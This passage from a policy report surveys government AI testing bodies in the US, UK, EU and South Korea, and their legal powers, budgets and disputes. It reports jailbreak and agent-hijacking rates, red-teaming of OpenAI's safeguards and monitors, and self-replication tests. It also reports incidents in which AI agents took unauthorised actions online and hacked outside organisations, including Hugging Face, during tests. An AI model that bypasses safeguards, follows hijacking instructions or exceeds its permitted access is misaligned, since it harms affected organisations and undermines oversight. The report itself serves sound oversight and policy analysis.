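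V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the Chinese model about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. Some of the scores help to explain the difference:

| Benchmark | Subject | Can the public see the tasks? | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 71% | 32% |
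| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | No | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 99% | 96% |

V4 Pro trailed far behind on both benchmarks with hidden tasks. That fits the common worry that public benchmarks overstate a model's ability because their questions can end up in its training data. But V4 Pro did worst of all on the public hacking puzzles, so hidden tasks cannot fully explain the gap. The eight-month figure averages a gap of 39 percentage points in hacking with one of three points in mathematics, so readers concerned with hacking would draw different conclusions from it than readers concerned with mathematics.

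CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model, but only for hacking ability. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes published their results on July 23, which gave defenders a few days' warning. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In one, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

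The other test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. By a standard calculation, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It shows that the model can complete such an attack, at least on a network with no active defenders and a deliberately built route in. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

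Lutnick used the first of these assessments, which covered three older DeepSeek models, to make a political point, saying in NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that it showed "American AI dominates". CAISI had compared the three with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. An agent running on that DeepSeek model was also 12 times as likely as one running on an American model to follow an attacker's hidden instructions, which is known as hijacking. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, and an American model matched the best DeepSeek model's performance at 35% lower cost.

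Later assessments fit that message less well. In 2026 CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks had worked on that Chinese model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when testers gave it the technical task of building an attack. CAISI also warned that anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, which makes refusal rates a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with it. These reports are the best evidence that the testers followed their data, since an institute under orders to show American superiority would have had little reason to publish them.

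### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

The institute is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, November 8, 2026). Transformer put the total for 2026 closer to $15 million, because the institute was also drawing on a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money.

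The institute's small, expert staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Yet the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This comparison may understate CAISI's work, some of which is classified, but the difference is hard to explain given the government's early access to the same companies' models.

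Leadership has been a bigger problem in 2026 than money. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him the same month and resigned on July 20, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Commerce gave no reason for Fall's departure and promised to name a successor within weeks, according to Quartz (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only in June, took over as acting head and still held the post on November 8.

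The institute is especially vulnerable to this kind of turnover because no law fixes its duties or protects its director, and its agreements depend on trust between its staff and the companies. Bills in Congress would write some of its duties into law.

### The halt to published reports

In June 2026 the administration ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, according to a Wall Street Journal report of June 9. A week earlier, Trump had signed an order directing the National Security Agency and other bodies to build a classified benchmark for cyber capability. There is a reasonable security case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of the attacks a new model can carry out could help an attacker choose which model to use.

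Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, was among the first to object in writing. In a June 26 letter to two White House officials, he supported a role for the National Security Agency but asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published tests help outside researchers and that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

Despite the halt, CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. The GLM-5.2 report included scores for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. Publication then seems to have stopped. ABC News reported on November 8 that the institute was no longer publishing its research, and late that month its home page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment.

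Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and party propaganda and to publish the results "as appropriate". In an August 13 letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such results. CAISI's assessments support him, since the 2025 report on DeepSeek included a propaganda test but those on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not. The V4 Pro report came out on May 1, so propaganda results had disappeared from the assessments before the June order to stop publishing. The security case for withholding these results is also weak, because a propaganda score would not help a hacker.

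Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by September 1, the blocked reports, the missing website section and the changes of director. He wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. This went further than the evidence, because Commerce had confirmed only that Fall resigned.

### Moving staff towards the White House

The latest dispute is about whom the institute's staff answer to. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the institute. By November 8,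 the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

Supporters of the move argue that test results matter only if they reach the people who make decisions. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Events in June support this argument. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government forced it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. But Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which a handful of presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. Supporters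 also hope that a higher profile will bring the institute more funding.

Critics fear that political staff will alter or withhold findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy. The news agency compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash new cars and publish the data. CAISI has no legal duty to publish anything, so outsiders would struggle to detect interference.

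There is no evidence so far that anyone has changed a test score. But the institute's director was dismissed and it was ordered to stop publishing, both while it still formally reported to Commerce. Its place in NIST therefore gave it little protection, and returning to the old reporting line would not restore much. Regular publication would protect it better, because other researchers could repeat the tests on any model they could obtain. The move had also not brought the hoped-for benefits by November 8, when the institute's allocation was still $10 million and it still had no permanent director.

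## The UK AI Security Institute and the promised AI bill

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, Stan (2026) reports from Bloomberg in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Like the US institute, it depends on developers' consent. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for the companies behind the most powerful models, but Parliament had not passed any by late November 2026.

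### From taskforce to institute

British ministers long preferred to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), quotes a July 2022 paper that told existing regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The release of ChatGPT that November strengthened doubts about this approach.

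In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce with £100 million to spend, and in September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, hired experts so that the government could examine advanced models itself, without relying on what developers chose to publish.

On November 1 and 2, 2023, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, joined by delegations from 27 other countries. The resulting declaration created no legal duties, but Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international statement on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute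 to do that testing for Britain.

The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Its *Fourth progress report*, published that month, also announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models the institute tests. By 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Legally, it began as part of the science and technology department, though it calls itself a startup in government, and no statute sets out its duties. Ministers can therefore redirect it as easily as their American counterparts can redirect the US institute.

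On February 14, 2025, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse of AI. The US institute made a similar shift towards national security less than four months later.

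### What it tests and what it publishes

UK AISI gets unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and it can download open-weight models like anyone else. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main subjects of the institute's tests as cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. The institute has also released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so that outside researchers can build and repeat tests with the same tools.

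For its first two years it published little about the results. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models, but it had shared its findings mainly with companies and within government, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on December 18, 2025, was its first public overview. Some of its measures compare earlier and later models directly:

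| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success at apprentice-level hacking tasks | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Success at tests of skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

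In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete hacking tasks normally requiring a person with ten years' experience. It measured the difficulty of such tasks by how long they take a human expert, and found that the length of the tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.

In biology, the testers asked non-experts to write a plan for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Those with access to AI models were almost five times as likely to produce a feasible plan as those with only the internet. A feasible plan does not guarantee a successful experiment, because the person must still obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. The institute ran its tests of self-copying in simplified environments and thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

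A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly any forbidden request. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours suggests that developers can make misuse much harder when they try. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, and safeguards varied widely in strength between developers. It estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that one company guards well may therefore be available within a year in a model whose safeguards users can remove.

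These figures describe the models of 2025, which newer models have overtaken. The institute also reported trends across the industry without ranking named companies, so Parliament could learn from the figures that safeguards differ, but not whose were worst.

### A fix at OpenAI

OpenAI has given one of the fullest public accounts of what the testing changes. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, two months before the company released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer on its own. In a September 2025 post, OpenAI said it had let the testers use unreleased versions of its safeguards, use models with some protections removed, and read the reasoning of the monitor that screened for dangerous requests.

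The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said some of these led it to make engineering fixes, change how it enforced its policies and retrain the classifiers that detect forbidden content. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company might have found some of the faults without help. But the cooperation let the testers see the monitor's reasoning, which they could not have seen through an ordinary account after launch.

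### How the institute lost early access in September 2026

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed the institute anything close to pre-release testing. The institute's access later improved, and it came to test Anthropic's models routinely.

Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left out the British testers, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models from then on.

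On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Washington made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

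A senior US official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy had not previously stopped British testers from getting Anthropic's models before release. US officials may have finished early enough in the past to leave the British some time, but neither government has published the terms.

The hold was a request, and no British or American statute required the companies to follow it. But both companies depend on the US government in other ways, and the British institute, which had no legal powers, had no comparable leverage. Once a model was on sale, the testers could examine the public version, but they had lost the chance to report faults before launch.

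Washington reversed its position within three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on October 12, citing the Telegraph, that American developers could again share models early without trouble from the administration. The same day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. Narayan had lobbied for the change and told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that testing would continue. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

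### A promise made in 2024

Before any of these disputes, Labour proposed in its 2024 election manifesto binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the session of Parliament, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not list an AI bill.

In November 2024 Kyle said that a law would follow within a year that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. This would have fixed the institute's two main legal weaknesses, which were its dependence on developers' consent and on whoever ran its department.

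In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June the paper reported a second delay. Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, and it would have to wait for the next parliamentary session. Adding copyright tied a measure aimed at a few companies to a bitter dispute between the technology and creative industries.

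The next session brought no frontier AI law. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that by September 2026 members of the House of Lords were calling for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems. A month later, the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

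Ministers then turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On October 12 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore using the bill and the rules around it against AI risks, including systems that escape human control. The government would also look at how companies should report serious incidents and near misses. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks.

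A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described its purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry. They make such legislation under powers in an Act, much as US agencies make rules under a statute.

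In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly. On this reading, if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions if it refused. The two descriptions are compatible, because ministers can use a broadly worded power for a narrow purpose at first.

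Smith's complaint about procedure is strong, because the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament roughly one day to examine it. Her economic argument is weaker. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law when developers made those decisions, so such a law cannot explain the British figure. The figure does show that companies sometimes launch without Britain, which limits how much a British regulator can demand of them.

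The clause is also narrower than the 2024 promise in one respect. Labour proposed rules for developers of powerful models, whereas on Smith's account the amendment would apply to developers because they supplied an essential service. No customers rely on a new model for such a service before its release, so it is unclear whether the clause could guarantee early access to it.

The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the cybersecurity bill on November 24. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described it as progressing through Parliament. At the end of November, the bill was close to completion, but Britain had no separate bill for the most powerful AI models.

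### Whether the institute prepares for a law or replaces one

One view of these three years is that Britain was right to build expertise before legislating. A law on frontier models needs tests that officials can run and staff who can tell a real danger from a marketing claim. The government had few of either in 2023, and UK AISI now supplies both. It is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the state should respond to an incident involving AI agents, preparation of the kind an incident-reporting law would require.

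But expertise has not produced the decisions that a law depends on. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, identified ten gaps in Britain's rules. The first was that nobody had defined which harms were acceptable and where the thresholds lay. An institute can measure how often a model helps a novice plan a dangerous experiment, but it has no mandate to decide what rate is acceptable. The committee argued that this decision belongs to a government accountable to Parliament.

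The less favourable view is that the institute relieved the pressure to legislate. While developers cooperated, ministers could point to a respected testing body when asked what they were doing about AI. The timing offers some support for this view. The bill was repeatedly delayed while access was improving, and the government tabled its amendment less than six weeks after news broke that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1.

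Other events could explain the same timing. The peers called for emergency powers before the news about Mythos 5.1. According to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, UK AISI had disclosed in August that AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of its tests. The delays of 2025 also had causes unrelated to the institute, namely the wish to stay close to Washington and the dispute over copyright. The institute probably made the delay easier to defend without causing it.

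Evidence from other countries is also inconclusive. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in verification, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Governments may set up institutes first because rules need them, or stop there because institutes are easier to create. A survey taken at a single date cannot show which explanation is right. South Korea has both an institute and a statute, so having an institute does not prevent a country from legislating.

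It is also uncertain how much a statute would have helped in September. The committee lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models as its second gap, and notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. But it acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company might then face a British demand for early access and an American request to refuse it, and might launch late in Britain or not at all. A law would have given the institute a firmer claim, but the law's practical value would have depended on how much the company wanted British customers.

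### The Seoul commitments, the network of institutes and Germany

Britain has also tried to influence developers through international agreements. At the Seoul summit, which Britain hosted with South Korea, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The pledge gave legislators a practice that companies had already accepted, and later laws in California and the EU made similar documents compulsory.

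The pledge is much weaker on access for testers. Companies should consider evaluations "as appropriate" by, for example, independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies those governments think suitable. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so under this wording they could leave out the British institute in September 2026 at the White House's request without clearly breaking their promise.

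The Seoul summit also led to an international network of AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Commission as members. In December 2025 it took a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. It cannot bind its members or any company. In an early exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's open-weight models and found that small differences in set-up could change the scores. Shared methods matter for binding rules because a legal threshold is hard to enforce if two competent laboratories get different results when testing the same model.

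Germany's new AI Security Institute can add technical evidence and staff to an existing legal regime. Developers that sell general-purpose models in Germany already have duties under the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them. UK AISI, by contrast, depends on developers agreeing to fix the faults it finds.

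## Bodies backed by statute in the European Union and South Korea

The European Union and South Korea passed AI laws first and then gave public bodies the job of applying them. Both laws cover foreign developers. The EU can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros, while the highest fine in South Korea is about $20,000.

### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept by the Parliament's research service. The final text appeared in July 2024. As an EU regulation, the Act binds companies directly in all 27 member states. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market,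 wherever they are based (see the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

Since August 2, 2025, providers of such models have had to keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties.

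The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. A model with 1 trillion parameters passes that threshold after about 1.7 trillion training tokens. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

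Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

Biden's order required companies to report what they had done about safety, whereas Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires them to reduce risks. But the Act does not require companies to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, or give the Office a routine right to test models before release.

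### How the Code of Practice fills in the detail

Article 55 is only a few sentences long and does not specify how much testing is enough. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that covers this in much more detail. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance by some other means (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

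The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers based on measurable model capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has, and the signatory estimates when its models will reach that tier, which gives officials time to prepare. The signatory also sets trigger points, such as an amount of training compute or a stage of development, at which it will run further evaluations.

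Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and the safeguards it has chosen. Independent evaluators should normally test the model too, but the Code allows exceptions, such as when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

A company has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for other harms. Filing a report does not count as admitting fault. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI notified the EU under these rules that its models had hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

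Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

A company that signs the Code and follows every step of it could still face an investigation. Under the Act, only compliance with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally adopted, creates a legal presumption that a company is following the law. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

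### From an information request to a fine

The Act gives the Commission several powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. The Office does not have to use all of them in every case.

| Power | What the Office can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents, test results and explanations | It must state its legal basis and purpose |
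| Evaluate (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code | The documents were insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risk |
| Require measures (Article 93) | Tell the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | Limit the model's sale in the EU or end it | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
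| Fine (Article 101) | Impose a penalty up to the legal ceiling | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The EU can fine a company for refusing an information request even if the company's model is safe, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out. The British and American institutes have no comparable power.

The ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

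maximum fine = max(0.03 × turnover, €15 million)

A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to 3% of it, or €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million instead, or 7.5% of its turnover. The €15 million maximum applies to any developer with a turnover below €500 million, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller developers. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

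### What the Office has done since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the Office depended on goodwill, much as its British counterpart does. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments in the spring of 2026, the company offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, pointed out at the time that such access would become mandatory from August where necessary, Agence Europe reported.

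The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on August 2, 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that want to report the provider of a model they build on. Under Article 111 of the Act, providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

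The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision up to then as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their paperwork ready.

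On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents before. On October 9 the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on models escaping control and on whether companies can still monitor them.

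The Office then concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

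Any case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is a weaker defence if the model was already on sale than if it was unreleased, because the duty to assess and reduce risk applies to a model on sale whatever the company is doing with it. No court has ruled on the point.

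Four months of letters is a modest record, but the companies answered them under threat of a fine.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, late technical standards and slow preparations in member states made compliance harder than expected. The main standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Most of the delay concerns "high-risk" systems, which are AI products used in sensitive areas such as hiring, or as safety components of machinery and other regulated goods.

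| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |
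| Enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | No change |

The amendments also weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and now require only measures to support that understanding. But legislators also banned systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026.

Frontier developers gained almost nothing from the delays. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. Part of the reason is that model providers had had detailed guidance from the Code since July 2025, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for most of their standards.

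The Office also gained authority over many AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained it, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include systems for law enforcement and border management. For the systems the Office supervises, the new Article 75a, reproduced on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. They cannot use these powers to enter premises outside the EU, such as a laboratory in California. They can also charge a company that broke the rules for the cost of the investigation. Because the new powers cover AI systems, officials must still rely on the older articles to examine a model that the company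 has not built into any product.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that postponement does not fix. Her criticism applies less to general-purpose models, whose rules went ahead on schedule.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

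South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of it promotes the industry by supporting data centres, training data and small firms. The rest sets duties for companies, including telling users when they are dealing with generative AI.

Article 32 covers the most advanced models. The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's figure and the same as in Biden's order. The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of serious and widespread harm to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the science ministry said that no model yet met all the criteria. A company whose system meets them must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety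 incidents, and send the results to the ministry.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics research institute, a month before the Assembly voted on the Act. Article 12 then gave it a legal basis and listed its tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and standards, and working with institutes abroad. A legal basis is part of what British ministers promised their own institute in 2024 and have not delivered. The protection is limited because the article allows the science minister to run an institute but does not require it.

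The institute has no enforcement powers, but the minister can demand documents, send investigators and order a company to stop or correct a violation. Fines go up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and apply to only three failures: not telling users about AI, not appointing a required domestic representative, and disobeying an order from the minister. A developer that neglected its duties under Article 32 would therefore be fined only if it also disobeyed an order. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027. A $20,000 fine is too small to change a large developer's plans. The Act matters more for the reports it could bring the government, and as a framework to which legislators could later add heavier penalties.

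### Whether statutes date too quickly

Critics of the AI Act can point to several problems in its history. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first day of enforcement. Legislators had to add the chapter on general-purpose models halfway through the legislative process, and later postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the standards were not ready.

Defenders of these laws can reply that legislators expected the thresholds to become outdated. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and South Korea's government can change its threshold by decree. The Code can change without an amendment to the Act. Amending the Act can also be fairly quick. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later, roughly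 as long as a significant US agency rule can take. The Omnibus postponed duties, which is politically easier than adding them, though it also added the new bans.

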